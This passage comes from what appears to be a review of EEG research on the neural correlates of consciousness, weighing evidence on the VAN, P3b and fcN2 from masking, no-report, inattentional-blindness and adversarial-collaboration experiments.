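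Dembski and colleagues test a proposed NCC by asking whether it ever occurs without the experience and whether the experience ever occurs without it. A few good experiments showing either can rule a signal out, even if many others have found a correlation. The P3b fails because the experience can occur without it. In one experiment with masked digits, the P3b correlated with awareness when people judged the digit's magnitude but not when they judged its colour. Participants in Del Cul and colleagues' experiment had also judged magnitude.

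An experiment on touch supports the same conclusion with better control over the task. When people only had to detect a weak touch, the P3b correlated with feeling it. In a second task, they had to decide whether the presence or absence of a touch matched a visual signal. This made feeling nothing as relevant to the task as feeling the touch, and the correlation disappeared.

Researchers can also isolate the experience by removing the stimulus. In *Event-related potential correlates of consciousness in simple auditory hallucinations* (2025), Filimonov, Lenkkeri and colleagues trained people to expect a barely audible tone at a fixed time after a dot. Each of six blocks began with 20 such tones. Only 25 of the next 100 trials contained a tone, and participants rated every trial as not heard, weakly heard or clearly heard. The 23 people in the analysis reported a tone on an average of 91 of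 the 450 silent trials. Compared with silent trials on which people heard nothing, these trials showed a negative difference from 194 to 296 ms and no late positivity.

On trials with real tones, however, the late positivity was significant and the early negativity was not. The researchers attribute the latter result to four participants who had ten or fewer unheard tones to compare. If the late positivity reflects judging and reporting, its absence for imagined tones is also puzzling, because participants rated those tones just as they rated real ones. On some silent trials, participants may have attended more closely at the moment they expected a tone, which could explain both the false report and the early negativity.

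### The evidence since 2020

In *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness* (2026), Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo reviewed 53 vision studies published from 2020 to July 2025. By their count, 49 found a VAN, three did not and one was inconclusive. No study linked the late positivity to awareness alone. It also varied with the task, accuracy, attention, emotion and how willing people were to say they had seen something.

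The count is slightly generous, since it includes a study by She and colleagues that, as the reviewers note, did not examine the VAN. It also gives a barely significant result the same weight as a large and precise one. Thirty of the studies measured the waves in time windows taken from earlier research. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever window gives the result they want, but it also means most of the studies looked for the VAN where others had already found it. Koivisto and Revonsuo were reviewing evidence for their own proposal, as they had in three earlier reviews.

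Only seven of the 53 studies used a no-report design, so most of the evidence comes from people who were judging what they saw. In 23 studies they chose between fixed answers, and in 15 they rated how clear the experience was. A person can guess a fixed answer correctly without seeing anything, so some of the "seen" trials in those 23 studies may not have involved an experience.

Each of the three studies without a VAN has a feature that might explain its absence. One showed faces away from the centre of vision, where early responses are weaker. Another counted trials as "unaware" if people saw the face but missed its expression, so the aware and unaware trials both included consciously seen faces. The third used an unusual set of electrodes. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has shown that the VAN would have appeared with different methods.

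Filimonov and colleagues infer from the newer studies that the VAN marks the duration of an experience as well as its start. Hense and colleagues (2024) showed patterns of lines that formed faces in the background of a display. Filimonov and colleagues report that the VAN in that study lasted as long as the stimulus, up to 1000 ms, with no late positivity. Lanfranco and colleagues (2024) found a VAN for unmasked pictures shown for only 4.4 ms, and the shortest VAN in their study lasted about 30 ms.

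A correlate of experience should last in this way, because people keep seeing a picture as long as it is in front of them. But they may also keep attending to it, and what looked like one long wave may have been a series of overlapping brain responses.

The VAN's timing varies more than the average values suggest. Railo and colleagues describe experiments with faint stimuli in which it peaked at about 400 or 460 ms, well within the usual range of the P3b. They conclude that it reflects a set of processes rather than a single event. That may be correct, but the more the wave's timing can vary, the easier it is to count any negative difference over the back of the head as a VAN.

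### Awareness or attention

Attention produces negative waves in the same place and at the same time as the VAN. When people look for a particular colour or shape, stimuli that have it evoke a more negative response, the selection negativity, at about 200 ms. When they attend to an object on one side, a similar wave, the N2pc, appears over the opposite hemisphere. Researchers calculate these waves by subtracting the response to irrelevant stimuli from the response to relevant ones, and the VAN by subtracting the response to unseen stimuli from the response to seen ones. But Bola and Doradzińska (2021), in *Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, point out that the two subtractions may reflect a single process.

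In 2008, Koivisto and Revonsuo tried to separate the VAN from the effects of attention. Participants looked for striped patterns with a particular orientation and stripe width. A mask followed each pattern after a short or long delay, which determined whether they saw the pattern. Brain responses to seen and unseen patterns began to differ just after 100 ms, but responses to patterns with and without the target features differed only after 200 ms. The early part of the VAN therefore seemed independent of attention to features.

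Bola and Doradzińska consider this evidence weak. The early experiments tested only 10 to 12 people each. They found no significant interaction between awareness and relevance and inferred that the two had independent effects, but small samples can easily miss an interaction. Later experiments found a VAN for irrelevant stimuli too, but a larger one for relevant stimuli. Two separate waves that overlap in time could produce this result, as could a VAN that depends on attention.

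Spatial attention poses a harder problem. In a 2009 experiment by Koivisto and colleagues, letters appeared at two places at once and participants attended to only one place. Unmasked letters evoked a VAN only at the attended place. If participants still experienced the unattended letters, experience can occur without a VAN. If they did not, experience depends on spatial attention, which conflicts with Lamme's view that local feedback is enough. Railo and colleagues accepted that spatial attention is a prerequisite. Participants had no reason to report on the unattended letters, so the experiment cannot show which alternative is true. More recent studies have found that the VAN does not depend on spatial attention, which makes the 2009 result harder to interpret.

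In 2024, Doradzińska and Bola tested their own challenge by showing masked faces to 41 participants. A face could attract attention through its emotional expression or because the task required a response to it. For neutral faces that were irrelevant to the task, the early part of the VAN (140 to 200 ms) was missing. The later part (200 to 300 ms) was present but varied with attention.

In reply, Filimonov and colleagues cite seven studies in which the VAN did not depend on task relevance. Five used no-report designs, and several used faces, so the type of stimulus alone cannot explain the disagreement. Filimonov and colleagues also argue that a task with reports is poorly suited to testing irrelevance, since every stimulus is somewhat relevant to a person who has to say whether it appeared.

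This is good evidence that the VAN does not require a task, but weaker evidence that it does not require attention, because a visible face can attract attention even if nobody has asked about it. Doradzińska and Bola reinterpret some opposing studies, noting that the task did change the overall voltage in the VAN's time window. A 2024 experiment by Ye and Lyu found that the VAN grew smaller and the late positivity grew larger when people had to report more often. This fits the idea that the two waves reflect different processes, but it also means that the VAN is not wholly independent of the task.

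In studies of faces, the VAN can also overlap with the N170, a negative wave at about 170 ms that faces evoke even when people do not see them. Twenty of the 53 recent studies used faces. Subtracting the response to unseen faces from the response to seen ones could reveal a change in the N170, a VAN or both. Combined EEG and fMRI recordings have placed sources of both waves in the right fusiform gyrus, which includes the fusiform face area. Doradzińska and Bola did not separate the two waves in their early window, so Filimonov and colleagues suggest that attention may have affected the N170 and not the VAN. By the same reasoning, some of the VANs in other studies of faces may partly be N170s. The reviewers propose showing barely visible faces alongside other objects at the same visibility, so that researchers can subtract the activity specific to faces.

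A change-blindness experiment by Busch and colleagues suggests that the VAN and the N2pc are distinct. People looked for a change between two displays. When they sensed a change but could not identify it, a wave like the VAN appeared without an N2pc. When they identified the change, the VAN was larger and an N2pc accompanied it. Railo and colleagues interpret the first case as faint experience before attention has settled on the object. However, the experiment does not rule out a link between the VAN and other forms of attention, and researchers dispute whether the N2pc reflects shifts of attention or the binding of features into an object.

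### The VAN as preconscious activity

A workspace theorist can accept that the VAN is a reliable sign of seeing and still deny that it reflects experience. In Dehaene's terms, it would be preconscious activity, strong enough to become conscious if attention amplified it. In the one-equation model of ignition, an input of 0.4 fades and an input of 0.6 ignites the network. If an experimenter subtracts the trials without ignition from the trials with it, a difference of 0.2 appears in the input before the network ignites. The VAN could be a difference of this kind, which precedes seeing and helps to predict it.

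Supporters of this reading also point to how each wave grows as a stimulus becomes easier to see. In the digit experiment, the earlier waves grew with the delay before the mask, but only the P3 jumped at the threshold for seeing. Railo and colleagues question whether a correlate of experience has to jump, arguing that experience may come in degrees and that the abrupt change partly reflects performance that was already near its floor or ceiling. In a 2022 experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, both the VAN and the late positivity grew gradually as people rated a stimulus more visible, so an abrupt response may not distinguish the late wave from the early one in every task.

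A better test would be to look for the same activity on unseen trials, where a preconscious signal should sometimes occur and a correlate of experience should not. Koivisto and Grassini found a hint of such activity in 2016. When people said they had seen nothing but guessed correctly, the response in the VAN's time window was more negative than when they guessed wrongly. They proposed that some participants had seen the stimulus faintly and were too cautious to say so. Bola and Doradzińska think it equally likely that attention had strengthened unconscious processing. They suggest using seen and unseen trials to identify the exact pattern of activity behind the VAN, then checking whether striking but invisible stimuli evoke that pattern. Even if they did, someone who shares Lamme's distrust of reports could say that people had experienced the stimuli without knowing it.

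The other half of the proposal, that the late positivity tracks access, has lost support even among those who proposed it. Filimonov and colleagues now call the late positivity an unreliable correlate of access, because it is absent when people see something irrelevant to their task. What they see is still accessible in Block's sense, so the late positivity seems to depend on putting the content to use. A VAN without a late positivity therefore doesn't by itself show experience without access. Filimonov and colleagues suggest that some other activity in the same late period may mark access. A workspace theorist could also consider the fcN2, a negative difference over the front and centre of the scalp that follows the VAN and occurs without report.

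## Masked pictures with and without report

If the late positivity depends on people using what they see, it should vanish when they see a picture clearly but have no use for it. Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and two colleagues tested this in 2020 with a masking method modelled closely on a 2001 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues. Most earlier experiments without report had hidden stimuli in less standard ways or left participants with nothing to do, so a defender of the P3b could attribute their results to the design.

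### The same masks with two tasks

Half of the trials showed a line drawing of an animal or an object for 33 ms. Every trial included two masks of jumbled line segments, shown for 100 ms each. On visible trials, a blank gap of 200 ms separated the drawing from each mask. On invisible trials, the masks came immediately before and after the drawing. The other half of the trials had no drawing, so that the experimenters could subtract the response to the masks.

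In the first half of the experiment, participants counted large green circles, which appeared on about 10% of trials, and gave their count after each block of 64 trials. The drawings were irrelevant to this task. In the second half, which used different drawings, participants pressed a button after every trial to say whether they had seen an animal, an object or nothing.

When participants had to report, they identified 98.2% of the visible drawings and answered "nothing" for 99.6% of the masked ones. For the half without report, the experimenters gave a surprise memory test instead. Participants said they remembered 86.3% of the visible drawings, 3.8% of the masked ones and 3.1% of drawings that had never appeared.

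The memory test is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Each visible drawing appeared about 30 times, so a person could recognise it after noticing it only once. The experimenters also planned in advance to exclude anyone who failed to recognise three or more of the eight visible drawings, which helped ensure a high average among the rest. Of the 33 people tested, 20 remained after all the exclusions.

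The P3b appeared only with report. With report, the average voltage between 300 and 600 ms was 7.98 microvolts for visible drawings and −0.43 for masked ones. Without report, it was −0.39 for visible drawings and 0.11 for masked ones.

To check whether the experiment was too small to find a P3b, the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 1,000 times more probable if there was no P3b than if there was one like the P3b in the report condition. A second calculation, which allowed for any P3b of at least 1 microvolt, also strongly favoured the hypothesis of no P3b.

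To make sure that people saw the unreported drawings, the researchers then removed the masks and tested 20 other people. The memory test now began with words, because vague familiarity with a drawing's lines would not help someone recognise the word "penguin". Participants said yes to 69.4% of the words for drawings from the half without report, and to 3.1% of the words for drawings that had never appeared. The P3b was again present with report (6.55 microvolts for drawings, 1.78 for blank screens) and absent without it (0.46 and 0.75).

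The participants could later say what many of the drawings had shown, so the drawings were accessible as well as visible. The absence of a P3b is therefore evidence against using it as a marker of either kind of consciousness, but it doesn't separate the two.

The result also doesn't refute GNWT, as the researchers stressed. Ignition might occur without producing a P3b, and EEG might miss activity in the frontal lobe. Later fMRI recordings with the same kind of masking found frontal activity related to visibility even without report. The original EEG recordings also showed another late difference, at about 600 to 800 ms, in both halves of the experiment. But the heavy masking changed the brain's response from about 70 ms onward, so this late difference may come from weaker early processing of the masked drawings.

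*Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* raises the further objection that many experiments of this type give participants a second task that can itself interfere with brain responses. Counting occasional circles takes little effort, however, and the researchers discarded every trial on which a circle appeared. They also looked for later activity, up to 1,000 ms, and found none with the P3b's scalp distribution.

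### Whether unreported pictures look fainter

Attention can make a pattern look higher in contrast. People who ignore a picture may therefore see it less clearly, and this could be why it evokes no P3b. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested this explanation with patches of grey stripes, whose contrast they could set from 0 (invisible) to 1.

All the patches had a contrast of 0.6. In the first part, 48 people counted green rings while the patches appeared, and then adjusted a patch until it matched the ones they had just seen. On average, they set its contrast to 0.33. After a second part, in which they reported the tilt of every patch, they set it to 0.57. Another group did the reporting task twice and showed no significant change, so the order of the tasks probably doesn't explain the difference.

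The unreported patches may have looked fainter, or people may have forgotten how the patches they ignored had looked. To test whether faintness could remove the P3b, the experimenters recorded EEG from 20 people and added a condition in which participants reported patches with a real contrast of only 0.3. Participants later matched these to a contrast of 0.39, compared with 0.60 for the stronger patches. The P3b was present for both contrasts, with no significant difference between them, and absent when participants did not report.

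This makes faintness an unlikely explanation for the missing P3b, though a moderate reduction could easily go undetected in a sample of 20. Chen and colleagues caution that inattention may affect experience differently than a weaker stimulus does. People still reported correctly on 96.3% of trials with the fainter patches, so the experiment doesn't test whether people fail to notice some unreported pictures.

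### Looking for something one cannot see

The drawings and patches were either relevant to the task or not, but participants were never looking for one kind of stimulus while ignoring another. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* (Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard, 2014) had used a fuller design with all four combinations of visible or invisible and relevant or irrelevant stimuli.

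Eighteen people watched a field of 400 short white lines. About once a second, the lines rotated to form a square or a new random arrangement, or four of them turned red. After 16 or 300 ms, the lines rotated again into another random arrangement, which served as the mask. In one task, participants had to tell squares from diamonds and press a button for diamonds. In the other, they had to tell four red lines from three and press the button for three. Squares and sets of four red lines never required a button press, so the movement of pressing could not affect the comparison.

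In a test after the recording, these participants detected none of the 16 ms squares or red lines and about 98% of the 300 ms ones. The table gives the difference in microvolts between the response to each stimulus and the response to a random arrangement shown for the same duration. A dash means the difference was not significant.

| Wave and stimulus | Seen, relevant | Seen, irrelevant | Unseen, relevant | Unseen, irrelevant |
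|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAN (200–240 ms), square | −3.19 | −1.58 | – | – |
| VAN (200–240 ms), red lines | −5.77 | −3.56 | – | – |
| P3b (380–480 ms), square | 7.72 | – | – | – |
| P3b (380–480 ms), red lines | 8.28 | 1.73 | 1.31 | – |

Squares produced a P3b only when they were relevant and people saw them. Red lines also produced their largest P3b when both conditions held, but they produced a small one when people saw irrelevant lines and when people failed to see relevant ones.

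The first of these exceptions could support a weak link between the P3b and seeing. But participants switched between the two tasks every 900 trials, so the red lines were only temporarily irrelevant, and some people may have kept noticing them. The drawings in the 2020 experiment had never been relevant when people first saw them, which may be why they evoked no P3b.

The second exception suggests that a P3b can occur without awareness, but participants may have glimpsed something red without being able to count the lines. The experimenters had excluded five people who detected at least one of the 16 ms colours in the later test. Others may have occasionally glimpsed a colour during the recording, which the test did not reveal.

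The VAN followed visibility more consistently, but it was twice as large for relevant squares as for irrelevant ones. An attention-related wave may have overlapped with it, or the VAN itself may reflect attention. Pitts and colleagues also suggest that people may have noticed relevant stimuli at more consistent times, which would raise the peak of the average. Another limitation of the design is that the visible stimuli lasted almost 20 times as long as the invisible ones. Subtracting the response to random lines removes the general effect of duration, but a square that lasts longer also gives visual cortex more time to process its shape.

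### Five delays and a wave at the front

Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, dealt with stimulus strength by varying the mask's delay in equal steps, as Del Cul and colleagues had done. Each face appeared for 8 ms, and a mask followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 ms after its onset. They adjusted the contrast individually so that each participant would see about half the faces at the middle delay.

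In one half of the experiment, participants reported after each trial whether they had seen a face. In the other, they pressed a button for a green ring, which appeared equally often with and without a face. The ring surrounded the place where faces appeared, so participants had to attend there but could ignore the faces. Half the participants started with each task.

In the report condition, people saw 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of the faces at the five delays, from shortest to longest. A brain signal that tracks awareness should show the same pattern, so the researchers set four criteria in advance. The signal should hardly change between the two shortest delays, rise significantly at each of the next two steps, and hardly change between the two longest delays. They used 15 people to choose the time windows and electrodes for their main measures, and tested those choices on another 25.

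When people had to report, the P3b roughly followed their reports, although it also grew between the two longest delays. Without report, it did not rise significantly above zero at any delay. The fcN2, the negative wave over the front and centre of the scalp, met all four criteria at 250 to 290 ms without report.

The fcN2 did not follow visibility when people reported what they saw. It grew between the two shortest delays, when people saw almost nothing, and stayed the same across the middle delays, where awareness changed most. Cohen and colleagues propose that the larger, positive P3b overlapped with the fcN2 and hid it. When they split all 40 participants by P3b size, the fcN2 matched the reports somewhat better in the half with the smaller P3b. They chose this analysis after seeing the results and call it far from definitive.

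Another possibility is that the fcN2 reflects something specific to the task without report. In the 2020 experiment, a negative wave over the same part of the scalp also appeared only without report, at about 300 to 420 ms, and the researchers suggested this as a possible explanation. The wave could, for example, arise when people notice a picture and dismiss it as irrelevant. An experiment that made people report without producing a large P3b could help decide between these explanations.

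### The dispute over the missing VAN

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues report that the VAN failed the test. Because the stimuli were faces, they could not separate the VAN from the N170, so they measured both together, at 140 to 200 ms. Without report, this combined wave was larger at the 33 ms delay than at 17 ms, although people rarely saw faces at either. It stayed the same between the 50 and 67 ms delays, even though the proportion of faces seen rose from 58% to 89%. With report, the wave grew as the delay increased to 67 ms, then shrank at longer delays.

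Filimonov and colleagues count this result as inconclusive, noting that the paper does not use a classical ERP analysis, which would compare seen and unseen faces at the same delay. The researchers instead compared the average response across delays, which includes the brain's response to unseen faces. Unseen faces can evoke an N170, so the growth between the two shortest delays could come from the N170, while a VAN in the same window followed awareness.

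The choice of window also matters because the analysis stopped at 200 ms, before the VAN's typical peak. The researchers added this analysis only after planning the rest of the study. The wave that passed their test falls within the VAN's usual time range. They acknowledge that others might call it a VAN, but consider it too far forward on the scalp. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the early part of the response to faces does not follow reports, but much weaker evidence about the VAN as a whole.

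Two of the four criteria require the signal to show little or no change. The researchers judged this mainly by the lack of a significant difference, so with 25 people they could have missed a small increase. However, in a separate comparison, an S-shaped curve fitted the fcN2 better than a straight line, so the result doesn't depend only on which steps reached significance.

The researchers also trained decoders to tell trials with a face from trials without one. With report, and at delays of 50 ms or more, a decoder trained at one moment after about 300 ms also worked at other late moments, which suggests a stable pattern of activity. Without report, decoders worked only near the moment they were trained on. Dehaene and others had taken this late stability as a sign of consciousness. But people presumably still saw the faces without report, when the stability was absent, so in experiments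 with reports it may partly reflect holding an answer in mind.

The ignition account also predicts that responses will vary most at the 50 ms delay, because a face at the threshold should ignite the workspace on only some trials. Without report, there was a hint of this between 250 and 350 ms, but responses did not vary significantly more at the 50 ms delay than at the 67 ms delay. With report, there was no sign of it.

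Cohen and colleagues suggest that the VAN may reflect a sensory representation and the fcN2 a minimal form of access, and that both may be necessary for awareness but neither sufficient. They cannot tell from scalp recordings where the fcN2 originates, but they think it could come from parietal cortex. If it does, a workspace theorist could count that area as part of the workspace, and a sensory theorist could count it as part of a zone at the back of the brain that supports experience.

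### Confidence, caution and unseen stimuli

If the P3b doesn't mark seeing, it may mark something that usually goes with seeing when people have to answer, such as confidence. In an earlier experiment, people looked for a change in one of four faces, and noticed changes produced a larger P3 only when people were confident. Ye, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence*, suspected that guesses had hidden the effect of awareness on the other trials. They showed 16 people faint striped patterns, asked whether they had seen each one, and had them rate their confidence on a four-point scale.

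After removing guesses (trials rated "not confident at all"), Ye and colleagues found a larger P3 for seen than unseen patterns at both remaining levels of confidence. The difference was 3.65 microvolts when people were confident and 1.62 when they were only slightly confident. With the guesses included, the difference at low confidence was no longer significant.

Confidence therefore doesn't explain the whole effect of awareness, but it may have no effect of its own. When people are only slightly confident, they are more likely to report a seen pattern as unseen or an unseen one as seen, and these mistakes shrink the difference between trials reported as seen and those reported as unseen.

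People also differ in how much evidence they need before they say they saw something. Mazzi, Mazzeo and Savazzi (2020), in *Late Positivity Does Not Meet the Criteria*, used instructions to change this response criterion. In a strict session, 24 people reported the orientation of a striped patch only if they perceived it clearly. In a lenient session, they reported it if they had even the slightest impression of it, and otherwise answered "do not know". They gave an orientation on 49% of trials in the strict session and 77% in the lenient one, although the patches were the same.

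The P3 was larger overall in the lenient session, and it changed more in people who shifted their criterion more. The late positivity, the difference between aware and unaware trials, was larger in the strict session. The VAN did not differ significantly between sessions. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that the late positivity reflects decisions made after perception and that the VAN reflects awareness.

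Their evidence that the P3 is sensitive to decisions is good, but the support for the VAN is less clear. When people become more lenient, some trials with faint impressions move from the unaware group to the aware group, so a signal that tracked experience from trial to trial might change too. In addition, answering "do not know" meant only that people could not tell the orientation, so they may have seen a patch on many of the trials counted as unaware.

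Expectation can also remove the late positivity without removing awareness, as it did in the 2011 experiment by Melloni and colleagues when people already held the target in mind. Other studies report the reverse, a P3b without awareness. Bernat and colleagues reported a P300 to rare subliminal stimuli in 2001, and Silverstein and colleagues reported a P3b to unseen stimuli in 2015. In a 2020 experiment by Doradzińska and colleagues, which Filimonov and colleagues include in their review, a person's own name affected the P3b whether or not the person was aware of it. As with the red lines, these results count against the P3b only if people did not glimpse the stimuli at all.

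### The P3b as entry into working memory

The best defence of the P3b as a signal of access comes from tasks in which several items compete to be reported. Hosseini, Zivony and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Attention Gates Access Consciousness*, reanalysed recordings from 23 people who watched two streams of letters and digits, each showing a new character every 100 ms. A circle or a square marked the digit they had to report. On 75% of trials another digit followed in the same place, and people sometimes reported that one by mistake.

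The researchers compared the P3 with the attention-related N2pc. To measure delays, they stretched one averaged wave until it lined up with another. When people reported the wrong digit, the N2pc came about 18 ms later, and the P3 also came later but had a similar peak size. They then drew many random samples from the 23 participants. In samples where the N2pc came earlier, the P3 tended to come earlier too. This link appeared for both correct and mistaken reports but was weaker for mistaken ones.

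Hosseini and colleagues take the P3 to reflect an item's entry into working memory and awareness, after attention has selected it. If the P3b marks entry into working memory, that would explain why people see a drawing without a P3b when they do not need to keep it in mind, and why the late positivity disappears when they already have the target in mind. The P3b would also still be linked to access, because a person who holds a digit in working memory can reason about it and report it.

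However, the P3b would be linked only to information the brain has accessed, not to everything it could access. On this reading, a missing P3b shows at most that viewers did not put the drawing into working memory, and is weak evidence about whether it was available to them.

The stream experiment also can't separate entry into working memory from preparing an answer, because people had to report a digit on every trial. Participants in the 2020 experiment remembered most of the unreported drawings, and could often recognise them from words alone, although those drawings had evoked no P3b. A defender could reply that many repetitions had built up a lasting memory without any single drawing having to enter working memory as a target does. Showing each drawing only once could test that reply, but people might then forget drawings they had seen perfectly well.

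## Inattentional blindness, from hidden patterns to a video game

Masks interfere with the brain's response to a picture, so they may cause part of the difference in response between seen and masked pictures. Researchers can also keep people from noticing a picture without a mask, by leaving it in full view and keeping them busy with something else. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed that people absorbed in a task can fail to notice a woman in a gorilla costume. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

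The gorilla test works only once per viewer, because people look for the gorilla after being asked about it. But measuring an ERP takes a hundred or more trials. In *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012) therefore looked for a stimulus that people could miss hundreds of times and then see easily once they knew about it.

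### Squares in a field of lines

Participants looked at the centre of a grid of 400 short white lines surrounded by a ring of eight red discs. About once a second, the lines turned to new angles for 300 ms. On half the trials the new arrangement was random, on 40% some of the lines formed a square, and on 10% they formed a diamond. The ring of discs shifted at the same moment, and on 10% of trials one disc became slightly dimmer.

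The experiment had three ten-minute phases with the same stimuli. In phase 1, participants pressed a key when they saw a dim disc. The square appeared 240 times, but the experimenters had not told participants about it. They then asked whether participants had noticed any patterns in the lines. They also showed participants six sample patterns, four of which had never appeared, and asked how confident they were that they had seen each one.

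In phase 2, participants looked for dim discs again, but the questions had alerted them to the patterns. In phase 3, they ignored the discs and pressed the key when they saw a diamond. This made the squares relevant, since participants had to tell them from diamonds, but a square never required a key press.

Twenty of the 38 people tested (53%) missed the squares throughout phase 1. After phase 2, everyone reported having seen them, and one person complained, "now I can't stop seeing the square!" Six people's EEG recordings were too noisy to use, which left 16 who had missed the squares in phase 1 and 16 who had noticed them.

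The first analysis focused on two negative waves over the back of the head. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, later measured the P3 in the same recordings. The table gives the difference in microvolts between the responses to squares and to random arrangements, with "ns" for differences that were not significant.

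| Phase and group | First negative wave (220–260 ms) | Second negative wave (300–340 ms) | P3 (350–550 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, squares missed | −0.64 | −0.03 (ns) | 0.04 (ns) |
| Phase 1, squares noticed | −0.54 | −0.69 | −0.07 (ns) |
| Phase 2, people who had missed them | −0.76 | −0.43 | 0.23 (ns) |
| Phase 2, people who had noticed them | −0.46 | −0.33 (ns) | 0.34 (ns) |
| Phase 3, people who had missed them | Present, but earlier | Larger and earlier | 3.06 |
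| Phase 3, people who had noticed them | Present, but earlier | Larger and earlier | 4.10 |

The first negative wave occurred whether or not people noticed the squares. Pitts and colleagues think it reflects the joining of separate lines into a contour. It comes late enough for higher visual areas to have sent signals back to lower ones. If it depends on this feedback, feedback in visual cortex can occur without awareness, which would count against RPT. However, the feedforward signal may have been slow because the participants were busy with the discs. Lamme could also reply that people experienced the squares without noticing them, much as Block says of the drill.

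The second negative wave occurred at about the time and place of the VAN, and it was absent only when people missed the squares. Among all 32 participants, those with a larger second wave in phase 1 gave higher estimates of how often they had seen the square (a correlation of 0.59, ignoring the sign). The first wave showed no such relationship.

The P3 appeared only in phase 3. In phases 1 and 2, even people who saw the squares produced no significant P3, although a weak one could have gone undetected. Only 7 of the 32 participants thought they had seen the square more than 100 times in phase 1 or 2, so the averages for "noticed" squares include many that people probably missed. A 3-microvolt P3 on one trial in ten would add 0.3 microvolts to the average, about the size of the differences in phase 2.

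In 2012, Pitts and colleagues compared their result to Block's distinction, matching the second negative wave to phenomenal consciousness and the later waves to access consciousness. But people could describe the irrelevant squares afterwards, so the squares were accessible too, like the unreported drawings in the 2020 masking experiment. They were more careful in the 2014 experiment with squares and red lines. Pitts and colleagues explained that changing a stimulus's relevance tests only "access of perceptual information for report", and assumed that people had conscious access in general whenever they saw the stimulus. Comparing phase 2 with phase 3 therefore separates seeing a square from doing something with it.

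### Faces, rare shapes and brain scans

In the first experiment, participants attended to a ring around the squares, so they may have missed the squares because they were attending to the wrong place. Shafto and Pitts (2015), in *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm*, dealt with this by putting the distracting task on top of the hidden stimulus. Short line segments sometimes formed a face. Twelve green dots circled over the same area, and participants watched for a dot that brightened. Of the 30 people in the analysis, 15 missed the faces throughout phase 1, although an intact face appeared 216 times.

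In phase 1, people who missed the faces showed no significant N170, the early wave that faces evoke (−0.19 microvolts), although Shafto and Pitts had expected it to persist during inattentional blindness. It measured −1.65 microvolts in people who noticed the faces. The VAN, at 265 to 305 ms, was also weaker in those who missed the faces (−0.20 microvolts) than in those who noticed them (−0.97). The P3b was absent in both groups until phase 3, when it reached about 2.7 microvolts.

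Shafto and Pitts think the N170 reflects attention to faces, since other experiments have found it without awareness. They consider the VAN a possible sign of conscious perception but accept that it could reflect a later kind of attention to objects. They note that the three phases could equally be called "inattention", "partial attention" and "full attention".

Schlossmacher, Dellert and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Awareness and Task Relevance on Early and Late ERPs*, used a sequence of shapes, some of them rare. Rare stimuli usually evoke a large P3b, so this was a demanding test of whether the P3b would be absent. Again, the VAN varied with awareness, and the P3b appeared only when the shapes were relevant to the task.

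In 2021, Torge Dellert and colleagues repeated the face experiment while recording EEG and fMRI together. Awareness of the faces was accompanied mainly by activity in the fusiform gyrus, along with the N170 and the VAN. Strong activity across frontal and parietal areas, and the P3b, appeared only once the faces became relevant. But fMRI revealed a smaller effect of awareness in prefrontal cortex, which EEG alone could easily have missed. The experiment is therefore evidence against a massive frontal response to everything people see, but not against a modest one.

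### The unseen phase always comes first

Experimenters usually vary the order of conditions so that practice, tiredness and boredom affect every condition equally. They can't do this with inattentional blindness, because people who know about the squares can't become unaware of them again. By phase 2, participants have been shown 240 squares and have spent ten minutes on the task. In the 2012 experiment, they reacted slightly faster in phase 2 than in phase 1 (601 ms against 614 ms), and their brain responses at 220 to 260 ms were smaller for both squares and random arrangements.

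Subtracting the response to random arrangements removes changes that affect both kinds of stimulus equally, but not changes specific to squares, such as those from repeated exposure to the same shape.

Comparing the two groups within phase 1 avoids the problem, since everyone is at the same point in the experiment. But people who notice the squares may differ in other ways from those who miss them. Such differences can't explain why people who lacked the second wave in phase 1 showed it in phase 2, and the order of the phases can't explain the difference between the groups in phase 1. A critic would therefore need a separate explanation for each comparison.

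However, attention could explain both. People who notice the squares spontaneously have probably given them some attention, and the questions after phase 1 direct everyone else's attention to the lines.

*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness with minimized post-perceptual processing* describes a design that avoids the fixed order by giving each group different information. Everyone counts large black rectangles as they cross the middle of a frame, while lines in the background form an abstract face. One group knows nothing about the lines, another knows about the lines but not the face, and the third knows about the face. The groups can then be compared at the same stage of the experiment, while doing the same task. But telling people about a face also gives them a reason to attend to it.

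The questions are another weak point. In the 2012 experiment, people answered them after ten minutes of squares, so they could have seen a few squares and forgotten. Those who chose the middle of the confidence scale were counted as having missed the squares. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that people who say they noticed nothing unusual can still, as a group, answer questions about the unexpected object better than chance. Some may have seen something but been cautious about saying so, although unconscious processing could also have guided their answers.

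### Pictures behind a video game

A design that asked about individual pictures immediately after they appeared would reduce forgetting and mix seen and unseen trials. The Cogitate Consortium built its second experiment this way. In this project, supporters of GNWT and of integrated information theory (IIT), which places experience mainly in the back of the cortex, agreed on experiments and predictions with researchers committed to neither theory. Its first experiment used pictures that everyone could see. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for both experiments.

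In the game, players move a coloured orb along the bottom of the screen to catch falling discs of the same colour and avoid the others. The difficulty adjusts to keep them busy. Every few seconds, a face or an object may appear on one of four squares rotating in the background, while scrambled pictures appear on the other three. The face or object stays at full contrast for 250 ms and fades over the next 250 ms.

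On some trials the game pauses 500 ms after the picture appears, and an arrow points to where it was. Players answer yes or no to whether something was there. The arrow gives them a chance to report a picture they saw before they forget it. Occasionally it points to a place where no picture appeared, which shows how often players say yes when nothing was there.

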